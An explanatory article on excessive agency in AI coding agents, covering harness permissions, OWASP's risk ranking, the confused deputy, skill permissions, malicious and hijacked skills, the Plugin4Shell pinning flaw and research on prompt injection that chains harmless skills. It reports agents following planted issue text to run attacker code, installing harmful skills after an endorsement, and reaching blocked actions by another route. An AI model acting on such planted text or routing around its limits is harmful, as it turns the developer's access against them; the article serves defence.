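# Excessive agency in AI coding tools: skill chains, sub-agents and the limits that contain them

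## Coding agents, their permissions and the meaning of excessive agency

A coding agent is a language model that works on software by calling tools, such as a file editor or a command shell, in a loop. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are well-known examples. A coding agent edits files and runs programs itself, whereas a chatbot returns text and a person decides what to do with it. The agent often runs on the developer's computer and under the developer's account, which can usually do many things the task doesn't require, such as reading private keys or changing a company database.

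OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security guidance, uses the term "excessive agency" for harm made possible when a system built on a language model has too much functionality, permission or autonomy. In a coding agent, some of this excess is visible in a settings file. The rest comes indirectly, through packaged instructions the agent loads, other agents it starts, and ordinary programs that can do more than the agent can do directly.

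### One request, from issue to fix

Suppose a developer types "fix the failing test described in this issue". An issue is a bug report in a project's tracker, and the developer may never have met the person who wrote it.

The model only takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open the issue itself. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that builds its input, runs its tool calls and enforces its permissions. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it.

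The harness first assembles the context, meaning all the text the model will read before it responds. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the context in OpenAI's Codex as a list: general instructions and tool definitions, a description of what the agent may touch and when it should ask for permission, the user's standing instructions, the current directory, and finally the request. Each message has a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in falling order of priority) that marks how much weight the model should give it. Claude Code also loads project instructions from a file, along with notes the agent saved in earlier sessions. The context therefore already holds text from several sources when the developer's request is added.

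A skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads when it seems relevant to a task. Claude Code gives the model only short descriptions of the available skills at the start of a session, and loads a skill's full text into the context when the model uses it.

Next the model proposes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its arguments. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* traces an almost identical task, fixing the failing tests in one file, through four turns. The model first runs the test suite in the shell, which reports three failures. It then reads the source file and the test file. In the third turn it edits the source and runs the tests again, and all three pass. The fourth turn contains only text, and a turn without a tool call ends the loop. Anthropic sets no default limit on turns. A cap of two would have stopped this session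 before the edit. The developer's request here needs at least one more call, to fetch the issue.

A proposed call has no effect on the computer until the harness runs it, and the harness checks its rules first. Claude Code has deny, ask and allow rules. According to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, the harness checks them in that order and applies the first match, so an allow rule cannot override a deny rule. Reading a source file in the project normally requires no approval. Running the test suite is a shell command, so a cautious configuration will ask the developer for approval unless a rule already covers it. The developer can approve the call once or tell the harness not to ask again. For a shell command, the second option permanently approves that command in that project directory, so a hasty approval can still apply months later.

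The permission mode, a session-wide setting, determines which actions trigger such prompts and which run without asking the user. Claude Code's manual mode asks before file edits and shell commands. Another mode accepts edits and common file operations but still asks about other commands. In auto mode, a second model called the classifier reviews actions in the user's place, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. Anthropic explained in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that it added the classifier because constant prompts kept people from starting a large task and walking away, and some developers had responded by switching the checks off. By November 2026, auto was Anthropic's built-in starting mode for terminal sessions in current versions of the product, so a model usually reviews risky commands for developers who haven't changed their settings. The classifier's approval is a prediction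 that the action is safe and fits the request. This is weaker evidence of consent than a person's click, though perhaps not much weaker when that person has already approved many prompts that day.

When a call is refused, the loop continues. The model receives a rejection message as the result of the call and, Anthropic notes, typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. A deny rule that blocks one route to a file therefore protects the file only partially if another route exists.

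If the call passes, the harness runs it, perhaps inside a sandbox, which is an operating-system boundary on the files, processes and network a program can reach. In Claude Code, a permission rule against reading a certain file blocks the built-in file tools and the common shell commands for reading files. Anthropic warns that the rule does not stop a script that opens the file itself, and a test suite is a collection of such scripts. A sandbox constrains the running process whatever its code contains, but it doesn't cover every tool. Bolin writes that the Codex sandbox applies only to the shell tool that Codex supplies. Tools from servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting outside services to a model, run outside the sandbox and have to supply their own limits. Claude Code's sandbox was likewise limited to shell commands and the processes they start, according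 to Anthropic's documentation of May 2026.

The harness then appends the result to the context and queries the model again. In Codex, all of the old input normally stays at the front of the new input until the conversation grows so long that the harness replaces it with a condensed version. Whatever the issue contained is therefore part of the input to every later decision, including decisions about files not mentioned in the issue.

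On a larger job, the model may also start a sub-agent, a second agent that does part of the work, such as searching the codebase for every caller of the broken function. A sub-agent in Claude Code has its own context, usually starts without the earlier conversation, and returns a summary to its parent. How much of the conversation it sees does not determine how much of the parent's permission it receives.

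When the agent finishes, the developer reads a short message and reviews the changes. Claude Code copies files before it edits them, so unwanted edits are easy to reverse, but Anthropic points out that the copies cannot reverse actions on a remote database or a live deployment.

### OWASP's definition and its 2026 ranking

OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* gives the fullest public definition of the problem. It describes a vulnerability that "enables damaging actions" when a model's output is unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated, whatever the cause. The triggers it lists include hallucination, a badly written but innocent prompt, text from an attacker and another agent that has been compromised.

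The definition of excessive agency applies whatever the cause, although security work usually begins with an adversary. Suppose an agent fixing a failing test empties a production table while trying to reset the test data. Someone may have planted an instruction in the issue, or the model may have confused two database addresses. In both cases, an account without the right to delete would have prevented the loss. The definition therefore places the fault in the system that gave the model's output so much effect. Because it groups attacks with accidents, it doesn't help estimate how often either occurs.

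OWASP traces excessive agency to three root causes. The first, excessive functionality, means a tool can do things the task does not require. OWASP's example is an extension for reading documents that can also modify and delete them. In the running example, the agent needs to read one issue, but the issue tracker connector can also close issues and change repository settings.

A coding tool has excessive permissions when the account it uses to connect to another system has more rights than the task requires. This can happen even when the tool has only the functions it needs. For example, a test that needs to read a few rows from a database might use a password from the developer's environment that also allows writing to the production database.

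Excessive autonomy means that a high-impact action goes ahead without independent confirmation. For example, an agent pushes a fix to the branch from which the company deploys after its tests pass, but before anyone has reviewed it. The agent could have the right tool and an account with the right permissions. The developer may well have wanted the fix to reach that branch, but only after reading it.

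Removing a function fixes excessive functionality, using an account with fewer privileges fixes excessive permissions, and requiring approval fixes excessive autonomy. In OWASP's example, a malicious message tricks an email assistant into forwarding private mail. Any one of the three fixes would have stopped the attack. OWASP lists logging and rate limits separately because they only reduce the damage.

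OWASP's advice to avoid open-ended tools where possible fits coding agents badly, because they depend on the shell, which OWASP names as an example. For a system that only needs to write files, OWASP suggests a narrow file-writing tool instead. Anthropic presents it as a feature that Claude can run anything a developer can run from the command line. The vendors have in effect kept the shell and put rules, reviewers and sandboxes around it, so the quality of those safeguards matters far more than it would for the email assistant.

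Excessive agency has climbed OWASP's list of the ten main risks to applications built on language models. Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026) places it eighth in 2023 and sixth in the 2025 edition. The August 2026 edition ranks it third, behind prompt injection and the disclosure of sensitive information. Earlier editions relied solely on a vote of practitioners, but OWASP (2026) announced that the project tested the new edition's vote against thousands of real incidents. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, told the security company ReversingLabs that the team gathered 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, then built classifiers that identified 6,639 of them as detailed enough to sort. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) reports that the vote kept 75% of the weight and the incidents received 25%. Excessive agency rose because the vote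 and the incident data both supported a higher rank.

The agreement deserves some credit, but the ranking is still mostly an opinion poll, and the incident counts are an unreliable check on it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten on raw counts. OWASP says this is because teams defend hard against injection, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database. That may be right, but if so, counts in the other categories also depend on what people defend against and choose to report. The list also doesn't single out coding agents. OWASP limits it to the model as a component of an application and refers readers to a separate list for agents once the model has tools, memory and downstream consequences. The definition of excessive agency applies easily to coding agents, but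 its third place in the ranking doesn't measure how often they cause harm.

Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, objected to the high ranking. He told ReversingLabs that reducing an AI system's agency also reduces its ability to find and repair its own security gaps, and that he would rather see systems that detect failures quickly and adapt. This argument is persuasive for a bad edit in a repository, where the tests fail, the agent sees the failure and the next turn corrects it. It works much less well for actions that nobody can undo, such as leaking a key, because the feedback arrives too late.

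### Intended and effective authority

Excess can be defined more exactly using two sets. The intended authority, *I*, is the set of actions the user meant to allow for the task. The effective authority, *E*, is the set of actions the agent can bring about. The excess is *E* \ *I*, the actions the agent can bring about that the user did not mean to allow. This definition also covers excessive autonomy if "push the fix after the developer has read it" and "push the fix unread" count as different actions and only the first is in *I*.

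Neither set is easy to write down. The developer who asked for a fixed test never said whether the agent may install a missing package, or change the test instead of the code, so *I* has to be inferred from a sentence and some shared habits. Permission rules are a rough approximation of *I*, written earlier with other tasks in mind. When *I* contains an action that *E* lacks, the agent stops, and the annoyed developer widens the rules, but an action in *E* that is not in *I* causes no problem until the agent uses it.

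*E* is the harder set to see because a settings file lists only direct grants. Suppose a harness lets an agent read the project's files, edit them, and send requests to a release service. The service holds the credential for a public package registry and can report the latest version number, publish a new version or withdraw an old one. None of the agent's three permissions mentions the registry, but if the service carries out every request it receives, the agent can bring about five things: reading, editing, reporting, publishing and withdrawing. Publishing and withdrawing are excessive if the task is to fix a test.

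Now let the service answer only questions about the version number. It is as powerful as it was, and the agent can still call it, but the agent's effective authority has shrunk from five actions to three. What a program adds to *E* is the part of its power that the caller can steer. If *G* is the set of direct grants and *R*(*p*) is the set of actions the agent can make program *p* perform by choosing its input, then

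*E* = *G* ∪ *R*(*p*₁) ∪ *R*(*p*₂) ∪ …

where the union runs over every program the agent can call, and over every program that those can start in turn.

The test suite is one of these programs. Running it executes the project's code, some of which the agent has just written, under the developer's account. Without a sandbox, an agent that can edit files and run the tests can run nearly anything. Anthropic documents a simpler case. Some development tools run other commands inside a prepared environment, and a rule that allows such a tool with any arguments also allows any command that follows its name. The developer who wrote the rule probably had only the tests in mind. Skills can similarly extend what an agent can do when the output of one becomes the input of the next.

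### Least privilege and the confused deputy

The standard remedy for excessive agency is the principle of least privilege, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Under this principle, every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. They argued for it mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error, which is close to OWASP's reason for ignoring the cause of a model's mistake. They also called for complete mediation, a check on every access to every object. OWASP adopts both ideas and wants the database or mail server, rather than the model, to decide whether a request is allowed.

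In the notation above, least privilege means shrinking *E* until it matches *I*. An administrator can work out a compiler's privileges once because its job stays the same, but a coding agent's job changes with each request the developer types. Any fixed setting broad enough to deploy code is too broad for fixing a failing test. This is a large part of why designers look for ways to narrow authority at each hand-off and not just at the start of a session.

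A program can misuse its permissions even when those permissions have been carefully limited. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) gives the classic account, drawn from his experience at a time-sharing company, where many customers ran programs on one machine. The company's compiler recorded statistics about its own use, so the operating system let it write to files in its home directory, which also held the company's billing file. The compiler let users name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the operating system checked the compiler's permissions, which were sufficient, and let the debugging output overwrite the billing records.

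The compiler got its authority from one party and a file name from another, and it had no way to record which authority went with which name. Nobody had broken a rule, and the compiler had no bug in the usual sense. Tighter privileges would have solved only part of the problem. With permission to write to the statistics file alone, the compiler could not have written to the billing records, but a user could still have named the statistics file. Hardy's answer was the capability, a token that both identifies a resource and carries the right to use it. The user would have had to supply a token for the output file, and had none for the billing file.

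A coding agent is a deputy in much the same position, and prompt injection is the usual way to confuse it. Here the term means text in a file, web page or tool result that a model wrongly follows as an instruction. (OWASP's definition is broader and includes what users type themselves.) Whoever wrote the issue about the failing test may have no right to change the repository or read the developer's files, but the agent can do both. If a sentence in the issue leads the model to propose one of those actions, the harness receives a call from an agent that has permission to make it.

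A coding agent is in a worse position than Hardy's compiler. The compiler's user could choose only a file name, while text in an issue can influence which tool the model calls and with what arguments. The compiler's programmers could also have patched it, because its code treated file names and commands as different things. Parameterized queries protect databases in a similar way, by sending the command and the user's data separately so that the data cannot act as a command. A model's context has no equivalent, Jason Soroko of the certificate company Sectigo told ReversingLabs, so defences against injection can make it less likely but cannot rule it out. The role labels on a Codex prompt are meant to make the model give some text more weight, but they do not stop it from following the rest.

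OWASP's 2026 edition advises designers to assume that the boundary between instructions and data will fail, and to limit what the model can do and what its output can reach. Ordinary permission checks help limit this, but they consider only the tool and its arguments. A fixed rule that allows edits to the project will therefore allow both an edit the developer wanted and one suggested in an issue filed by a stranger. Claude Code's auto mode also compares the proposed action with what the user asked for, though this comparison relies on another model's judgment.

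## What a skill may do once it is loaded

A skill can be as small as one text file. *Extend Claude with skills*, Anthropic's documentation for the feature in Claude Code, includes an example that would suit the developer with the failing test. The skill's description is "Fix a GitHub issue", and its five instructions are to read the issue, understand the requirements, implement the fix, write tests and create a commit. The developer asked only for a fix, but the skill's author added the commit and had to guess whether the people who load the skill would want one.

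### Description, instructions and scripts

A skill's only required file, SKILL.md, usually starts with a header of named fields. The most important is the description, which the model uses to pick a skill that seems to fit the request. Whoever writes the description therefore has a good deal of influence over when the skill runs, and a vague one may lead the model to use the skill for tasks its author never considered. Claude Code cuts off each description at 1,536 characters. The user can also start a skill by typing its name.

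An author can let only the user invoke a skill, which Anthropic recommends for tasks with side effects, such as deployment. Claude Code then keeps the skill's description out of the model's context and blocks the model from loading the skill. It also tells the model not to carry out the same steps another way, but it doesn't enforce that instruction. The model still has shell access and may be able to deploy without the skill.

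A skill in a project's folder replaces one of Claude Code's bundled skills if the two share a name. A repository can therefore change what the built-in code review command does for the people who work in it.

When a skill loads, its instructions enter the context as a single message and stay for the rest of the session. If Claude Code condenses a long conversation, it puts back the first 5,000 tokens (word fragments) of each recently used skill, up to 25,000 tokens in all. Instructions written for one issue can therefore still influence the model after the developer has moved on to something else.

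The skill's folder may also hold reference documents and scripts. The agent reads the documents when it needs them, but it runs the scripts without loading their text. This saves space in the context, but it also means the skill's instructions can lead the model to run a program it has never read. A skill can also contain commands that the harness runs before the model sees the skill, replacing each command with its output. Administrators can disable these commands in skills from users, projects and plugins, but not in bundled skills or those the organization manages centrally.

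### Why a skill has the agent's permissions

A skill normally has no account or permissions of its own. Its instructions are text in the agent's context. When the model follows them, the harness receives an ordinary tool call from the agent and checks it against the agent's rules. Bundled scripts run through the agent's shell, usually under the developer's account. A rule against reading a private key therefore doesn't stop a skill's script from reading it, just as it doesn't stop a test suite, and blocking either one requires a sandbox.

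A new skill adds little to the effective authority *E* of an agent that already has an unrestricted shell, because the agent could have written the same script itself. The skill mainly changes which actions the model is likely to propose. It can also let some actions run without an approval prompt. This enlarges *E*, because the definition given earlier treats an action taken with approval as different from the same action taken without it.

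Users tend to approve a skill without checking each thing it can do. In *Agent Skills in the Wild*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the term "consent gap" for the difference between what people approve and what the skill does. They cite a December 2025 demonstration in which researchers at Cato CTRL used a skill advertised as a GIF maker to download and run ransomware. Making a GIF didn't require downloading and running a program, but the skill inherited the agent's ability to do so.

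### Restricting tools and approving them in advance

A skill's header can mention tools in two easily confused ways. The table compares Anthropic's Claude Code with its claude.ai chat service and its Skills API, which developers use to add skills to their own applications.

| Header field | Effect in Claude Code | Upload to claude.ai or the Skills API |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `allowed-tools` | Listed tools run without a prompt until the user's next message. Every other tool stays available. | Accepted |
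| `disallowed-tools` | The model loses the listed tools until the user's next message. | Fails with an error |
| `disable-model-invocation` | Only the user can start the skill. | Fails with an error |

Listing a tool under `allowed-tools` approves it in advance but doesn't block unlisted tools, which remain subject to the session's usual rules. A skill that lists only reading tools can therefore still edit files, and it can do so without asking if the developer has chosen the mode that accepts edits. To make the skill read-only, its author has to list the editing tools under `disallowed-tools`, and the shell as well, since a shell can also write files.

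The name `allowed-tools` can be misread as a limit on which tools a skill can use. A Chinese-language page from Anthropic, apparently older, describes the field that way and gives a safe file reader as its example. The field does not restrict tools now, though it may have in the past. Liu and colleagues illustrate the structure of a skill with a header that includes a "permissions" list, which is not among the fields documented for Claude Code. A reader could easily assume that some program enforces that list.

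In Claude Code, the harness enforces both tool fields. A sentence in the body such as "do not edit any files" is only an instruction, and Anthropic explains that instructions affect what the model tries to do but not what Claude Code allows. Because the harness checks deny rules first, a user's own deny rule should override a skill's advance approval.

Both fields expire when the user sends another message, although the skill's instructions remain. Expiry is a sensible limit on advance approval, but a single message can start a long task, and the approval lasts for all of it. Because the restriction expires too, a skill that began without shell access can still influence the model once the user's next message restores that access.

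Advance approval for skills stored in a repository takes effect only after the developer accepts a dialog saying that they trust the folder. Anthropic advises reading the project's skills before accepting, because a skill can grant itself broad access to tools. Someone who has just downloaded a repository to fix one test will probably underestimate how much accepting the dialog can allow.

The restrictions also don't carry over reliably from one product to another. Claude Code's skills follow an open standard called Agent Skills, which defines six header fields. Only one, `allowed-tools`, concerns tools. Claude Code adds its own field for removing tools, which an author must delete before uploading the skill to claude.ai. Codex and Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, also load instruction files with bundled scripts, but users can't tell from a shared file format which limits a particular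 product will enforce.

Where the harness sets no limit, the outcome largely depends on whether the agent follows a malicious skill. Vaughan (2026), in *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain*, reports a test by Yang and colleagues of 2,826 malicious skill files. The attacks succeeded in 95.5–96.1% of cases on Gemini CLI and 71.6–74.0% on Qwen Code, Alibaba's coding agent. The gap suggests that the choice of product matters, but even the lower figure is far too high for anyone to rely on the agent's judgment as the main defence.

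### How many skills are vulnerable

Those success rates are for skills that researchers made harmful on purpose. Liu and colleagues studied skills that people had published. In December 2025, about two months after skills arrived in Claude Code, they collected 42,447 skills from two public marketplaces, skills.rest and skillsmp.com, neither of which required a security review. They removed duplicates, skills with fewer than ten lines of instructions, non-English skills and those whose repositories had disappeared, leaving 31,132.

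The study flagged 8,126 of the skills it examined, or 26.1%, as containing at least one vulnerability. Its definition of a vulnerability is very broad, covering code written to harm the user, careless code that someone else could exploit, and patterns that might enable harm without any intent to harm, such as overly wide access to files. A skill counts as vulnerable if it installs a software package without specifying an exact version, which is poor practice but extremely common.

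In the detector's first stage, a scanner searched for suspicious patterns in code and instructions, and a set of language-model security filters looked for items such as hidden text and passwords. In the second stage, Claude 3.5 Sonnet read each of the 12,847 skills that either tool had flagged and assessed whether the concern was real in context.

To check the result, two security researchers labelled 200 skills by hand without seeing the detector's output, and found 63 vulnerable. The detector caught 52 of them (82.5% recall) and wrongly flagged 8 others, so 52 of the 60 skills it flagged were vulnerable (86.7% precision). With only 60 flagged skills, a standard 95% confidence interval for the precision is about 76% to 93%, which is wider than the paper's interval.

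These errors barely affect the total. If *s* is the share of vulnerable skills the detector catches and *c* is the share of clean skills it correctly passes, a flagged share *f* implies a true share of

(*f* + *c* − 1) / (*s* + *c* − 1) = (0.261 + 0.942 − 1) / (0.825 + 0.942 − 1) ≈ 0.265.

The false alarms and the misses nearly cancel out. Liu and colleagues estimate that the true figure is between 23% and 30%, allowing for sampling error and for some of the language model's verdicts changing between runs.

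The breakdown by type is less reliable. Prompt injection appears in only 0.7% of the full set, which the paper attributes partly to real rarity and partly to the difficulty of detecting manipulation in ordinary language. But the researchers who labelled the 200 test skills found prompt injection in 37 of them. Even allowing for differences in sampling, the two numbers are hard to reconcile, and the 0.7% is probably much too low. This matters because 88.5% of the skills contained only instructions and no scripts.

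Scripts do go with more trouble. The detector flagged 40.6% of skills with scripts and 24.2% of those without. (The paper says skills with scripts are 2.12 times more likely to be vulnerable, but that number is a ratio of odds. The ratio of the two rates is about 1.7.)

Vulnerable skills are usually not malicious. Nearly half of the flagged skills, 12.8% of the full set, had only low-severity problems such as loose version numbers or excessive permissions. Another 8.1% of the full set had patterns that could be either careless or hostile, such as sending data to an outside address. The remaining 5.2% had at least one high-severity pattern, such as deliberately obscured code or password collection, which according to the paper strongly suggests malicious intent.

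Even the 5.2% is a poor estimate of how many skills are malicious. Liu and colleagues reviewed the 87 highest-risk skills by hand and found clear signs of malice in 23. The share among all 1,619 high-severity skills is probably lower, since these were the worst cases. One skill in the high-risk group, a cloud backup tool with 2,847 downloads, quietly sent the user's keys and passwords to an outside server. Other skills are dangerous because of the work they are meant to do. The detector flagged 67.4% of skills for security testing, and a manual review of 60 of those found that about two thirds were behaving like legitimate tools.

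The survey is also biased toward undercounting malicious skills, because it had to leave out 7,353 skills whose repositories no longer existed, and malicious skills are more likely than others to have disappeared. It also counts each skill once, however many people use it, so it doesn't measure how often a developer encounters a bad one. Its best-supported finding is that about a quarter of published skills warranted closer inspection in late 2025, mostly because of carelessness.

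### Changes after review

A second review of a skill helps only if the skill doesn't change afterwards. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes a campaign that the security company Zenity Labs found on skills.sh, a public registry run by the cloud company Vercel. Attackers copied existing skills, published the copies, and later added code to steal passwords and keys. One family of these skills reached 1.7 million downloads. Vercel and Microsoft removed the malicious skills, but users who had already installed one had to delete it themselves.

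An attacker can also take over a skill that somebody else wrote, which the security company AIR calls SkillJacking. According to Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched*, AIR found 925 skills in active use that had been hijacked from their original maintainers, with a combined reach of 134,000 agents. Both figures come from AIR, which sells protection against this kind of attack. The attack is plausible even without these figures, because a user who trusted the original maintainer has little reason to notice that someone else now controls the repository.

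The usual defence is pinning. Many skills reach users inside plugins, which are packages that can also contain MCP servers and sub-agent definitions. A marketplace reviews one version of a plugin and records its commit hash, a 40-character identifier for an exact snapshot of the code. The agent should then install only that snapshot, even if the repository later changes.

In September 2026, AIR's Or Nevo, Dor Granat and Niv Hoffman disclosed a flaw in this defence, which they named Plugin4Shell. Constantin (2026) explains in *Plugin4Shell* that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI all asked for the pinned version but never checked that they had received it. Git, the version control system that stores the code, can interpret some names in more than one way. Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could use that ambiguity to make the agent install different code while it reported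 installing the reviewed version. Gemini CLI had a separate ambiguity with the same result.

Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default, and they repeated the unchecked step each time a marketplace moved a pin to a newer version. Substituted code could therefore reach people who had installed a reviewed plugin long before, even if they did nothing. An attacker still needed control of the repository. The version of the flaw in Claude Code, Codex and Copilot also required a repository host that allows branch names that look like commit hashes. GitHub rejects such names, but Bitbucket and privately run git servers allow them.

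A short check fixes the flaw. After fetching the code, the agent compares the version on disk with the pinned version and stops if they differ. The agent has to run this check because a marketplace can't see what git does on the user's machine. AIR told the vendors about the flaw in June. Anthropic fixed Claude Code in version 2.1.179 and OpenAI fixed Codex in version 0.146.0, which is good evidence that the flaw was real, whether or not AIR's figures for hijacked skills are accurate.

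Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot when Constantin's article appeared on 21 September. According to IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*, GitHub answered that its platform already blocks branches and tags that imitate commit hashes. The researchers replied that Copilot also accepts repositories hosted elsewhere. GitHub's block therefore doesn't cover plugins that a company keeps on its own server.

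Google declined to fix Gemini CLI because it is retiring the product, so existing installations remain vulnerable. It directs users to its newer agent, Antigravity, which avoids this bug because it does not use the pinning system that the attack relied on. Without that system, however, it is unclear how Antigravity users would keep a plugin at a reviewed version.

Even a correct pin covers only the files in the package. If a skill tells the agent to fetch instructions from a web page, the page's owner can change them at any time without touching the skill. The Hacker News (2026) drew this lesson from an experiment AIR ran in June 2026, and advised companies to vet what a skill points to as well as what it contains. The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* describes the experiment. AIR built a skill that claimed to make landing pages, got it into a popular marketplace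 and promoted it with an Instagram advertisement. Every scanner AIR tried rated the skill safe, but a scan at installation can't assess instructions added to a linked page later. AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, though it collected only the users' email addresses. The Hacker News was sceptical of that number because AIR was launching its own skill marketplace, but the scanners' failure is a problem however many agents the skill reached.

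## Chains of skills that are harmless one by one

Suppose the developer with the failing test has installed two skills that both passed a marketplace's review. One reads issues and code on GitLab, a service that hosts software projects. The other installs a project and runs it. Li, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis* that instructions in a public issue could consistently lead an agent from the first skill to the second. The agent then installed and ran a project of the issue writer's choosing.

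Both skills worked as intended. The GitLab skill only read an issue, and the deployment skill is meant to run projects. The agent connected them by choosing the deployment skill, and that skill's input, while the issue's text was in its context. The two skills formed a skill chain, a sequence in which the output of one skill shapes the choice or the input of the next.

No permission check covers that connection. According to Li and colleagues, the agent authorizes each skill call separately. It checks whether it may call the deployment skill, but not whether the contents of an issue may trigger that call. This is another example of the confused deputy problem, and reviewing each skill more carefully wouldn't prevent it.

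### Path risk

*Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (Xie, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem with a graph in which each skill is a node. An arrow runs from one skill to another if the first skill's output or side effects can influence the second skill's input, the decision to call it, or the agent's judgment of it. The arrows depend on the task, so a marketplace can't draw one graph for all its users. For example, a skill that lists files isn't connected to a reporting skill until somebody asks for a report on those files.

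For any path through the graph, let *a* be the chance that the agent takes the path and *q* the chance of harm once it has. The path's risk is

*r* = *a* × *q*.

Hiding the deployment skill while the agent reads issues lowers *a*. Making the developer confirm which project to deploy lowers *q*.

The number of paths grows quickly with the number of skills. Twenty skills give 20 × 19 = 380 ordered pairs and 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 ordered triples. Suppose one of these paths has *a* = 0.4 and *q* = 0.5 for a certain kind of task. Its risk is 0.2 per task, and over ten independent tasks the chance of at least one harmful outcome is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If the tasks are not independent, because the agent reads the same planted text each time and always reacts to it in the same way, they succeed or fail together and the chance stays at 20%.

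Xie and colleagues use a similar formula to combine the risks of many paths within one task. With an average risk of 0.001 per path, 6,840 triples have a combined risk of 99.9%. They call this an approximation for accounting purposes, and it probably overstates the risk. An agent takes only a few paths in any one task, so the average risk per path has to fall as the number of possible paths rises. A large collection of skills is much harder to review than a small one, but the danger doesn't necessarily increase in the same proportion.

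### How one skill's output misleads the next

Xie and colleagues built SCR-Bench, a set of tests for "skill composition risk" (SCR), around three mechanisms. The tests run in simulated environments, and a trial counts as harmful only if the agent takes the harmful step there rather than just describing it.

Capability flow happens when one skill finds a target and another acts on it. Each of the 150 test cases pairs a read-only skill with one that can, for example, change permissions or schedule a job. A trial counts only if the second skill acts on the target the first one found. Across nine models, the pair caused harm in 33.6% of trials when the request used neutral wording. Telling the agent to use both skills raised this only to 35.9%, so agents that connected the skills usually didn't need to be told to.

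By comparison, the read-only skill alone caused harm in no trials and the acting skill alone in 1.4%. The read-only skill's rate had to be zero, because a trial counted only if it included both a discovery and an action, which weakens the comparison. The differences between models are more informative. With neutral wording, DeepSeek-V4 completed the chain in 91.5% of trials, GPT-5.5 in 48.1%, GPT-5.4 in 4.4%, Claude Opus 4.6 in 1.3% and Claude Opus 4.5 in none. For the two Claude models, the pair was no more dangerous than the acting skill alone. GPT-5.5 was about eleven times as likely to complete the chain as its predecessor, GPT-5.4, so upgrading to a newer model can increase the risk.

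In trust transfer, a favourable security review makes a later action look safe. The researchers tested whether five models would install a harmful skill, running 401 trials per model without an endorsement and 401 more after a review skill had produced a reassuring result. The average installation rate was 1.1% without the endorsement and 83.9% with it. Claude Opus 4.6 installed the harmful skill in 25.2% of the endorsed trials, and each of the other four models did so in at least 96.5%.

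This is the largest effect in SCR-Bench, but it is a poor example of harmless skills causing harm in combination, because one of the skills is itself harmful. It does show that most of these models treat another tool's verdict as final. That is risky because, as AIR's landing-page experiment showed, a skill can pass every scanner and change its behaviour later.

Authorization confusion occurs when a model treats advice as permission. Ten models considered 118 risky requests in areas such as security, finance and personnel. They approved 15.7% of the requests after reading unrelated text and 27.0% after reading an ordinary description of a related task. They approved 34.0% when an advisory skill had produced an assessment that sounded like approval but did not grant it.

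The 71.8% increase in risky approvals emphasized in the abstract is the relative rise from 15.7% to 27.0%. But the 27.0% condition contains no output from an earlier skill, so that rise can't be an effect of chaining skills. The further rise of seven percentage points is a fairer estimate of what the advisory skill contributed.

For 52 of the cases, Xie and colleagues could also test an advisory skill that reported only plain findings. The models approved 18.4% of the risky requests after seeing these findings, compared with 14.6% after unrelated text and 39.6% after the approval-like assessment. Developers could probably avoid much of this problem by writing review skills that report findings without a verdict.

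### Searching a marketplace for dangerous chains

SCR-Bench uses skill pairs that researchers prepared for the purpose. To find dangerous chains among published skills, Li and colleagues built a program called KnotScryer. It first summarizes what each skill can take in, produce and affect, and records the passage in the skill's files that supports each claim. It then draws a link from one skill's output to another's input if the pair meets four conditions:

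- The input can accept that type of data. An input that takes text can accept a web address, for instance.
- The agent can see the output. A security scanner that writes its results only to a local log fails this condition.
- The agent can supply the input. A skill that needs a login token the agent doesn't have fails this one.
- The skills' own files contain evidence that the agent can see the output and supply the input.

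These links show only that data could move from one skill to the other, which is usually the reason for installing both. KnotScryer therefore searches for paths that break one of four policies, which cover private data leaving the machine, untrusted text entering the agent's instructions, code reaching a shell, and manipulative content reaching the agent's memory or settings. For private data, the search starts at an output marked private and follows the links. It reports a chain if the data reaches an operation that sends it out without authorization, and abandons the path if a step cleans the data or asks for explicit approval.

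KnotScryer next places an artificial marker at the start of each path and replays the recorded flow to see whether the marker reaches the dangerous operation. A language model then judges whether a plausible task would connect all the steps. The model can confirm or downgrade a chain but can't add new ones.

The conditions on what the agent can see and supply are important. Among 1,062 popular skills, a simpler method that mostly matched data types produced more than a million links, while KnotScryer reported 13 chains, all of which worked on at least one agent. Without the requirement that the agent can see the output, KnotScryer reported 126 chains, but only 40.0% of test runs succeeded. Without the requirement that the agent can supply the input, it reported 103 chains, with a success rate of 33.2%.

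The full search covered 13,598 skills that ClawHub, a public marketplace, had labelled clean as of May 2026, and found 612 chains. Li and colleagues tested every chain on three agent frameworks (Hermes, OpenClaw and OpenCode), each with three models. They planted text where the first skill would read it and gave the agent a generic task that called only for that skill. Then they checked whether the agent went on to run the last skill in the chain.

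On average, 79.2% of the chains worked. OpenCode, a coding agent, had the highest average at 86.0%. OpenClaw had the lowest at 71.7%, which the researchers attribute to a gateway that handles some of its skill calls and blocks certain network requests. The gateway can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.5 completed 51.1% of the chains on OpenClaw and 96.9% on OpenCode, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 92.3% on OpenClaw and 68.0% on OpenCode. A developer needs to know which model will run in a harness to choose the safest one.

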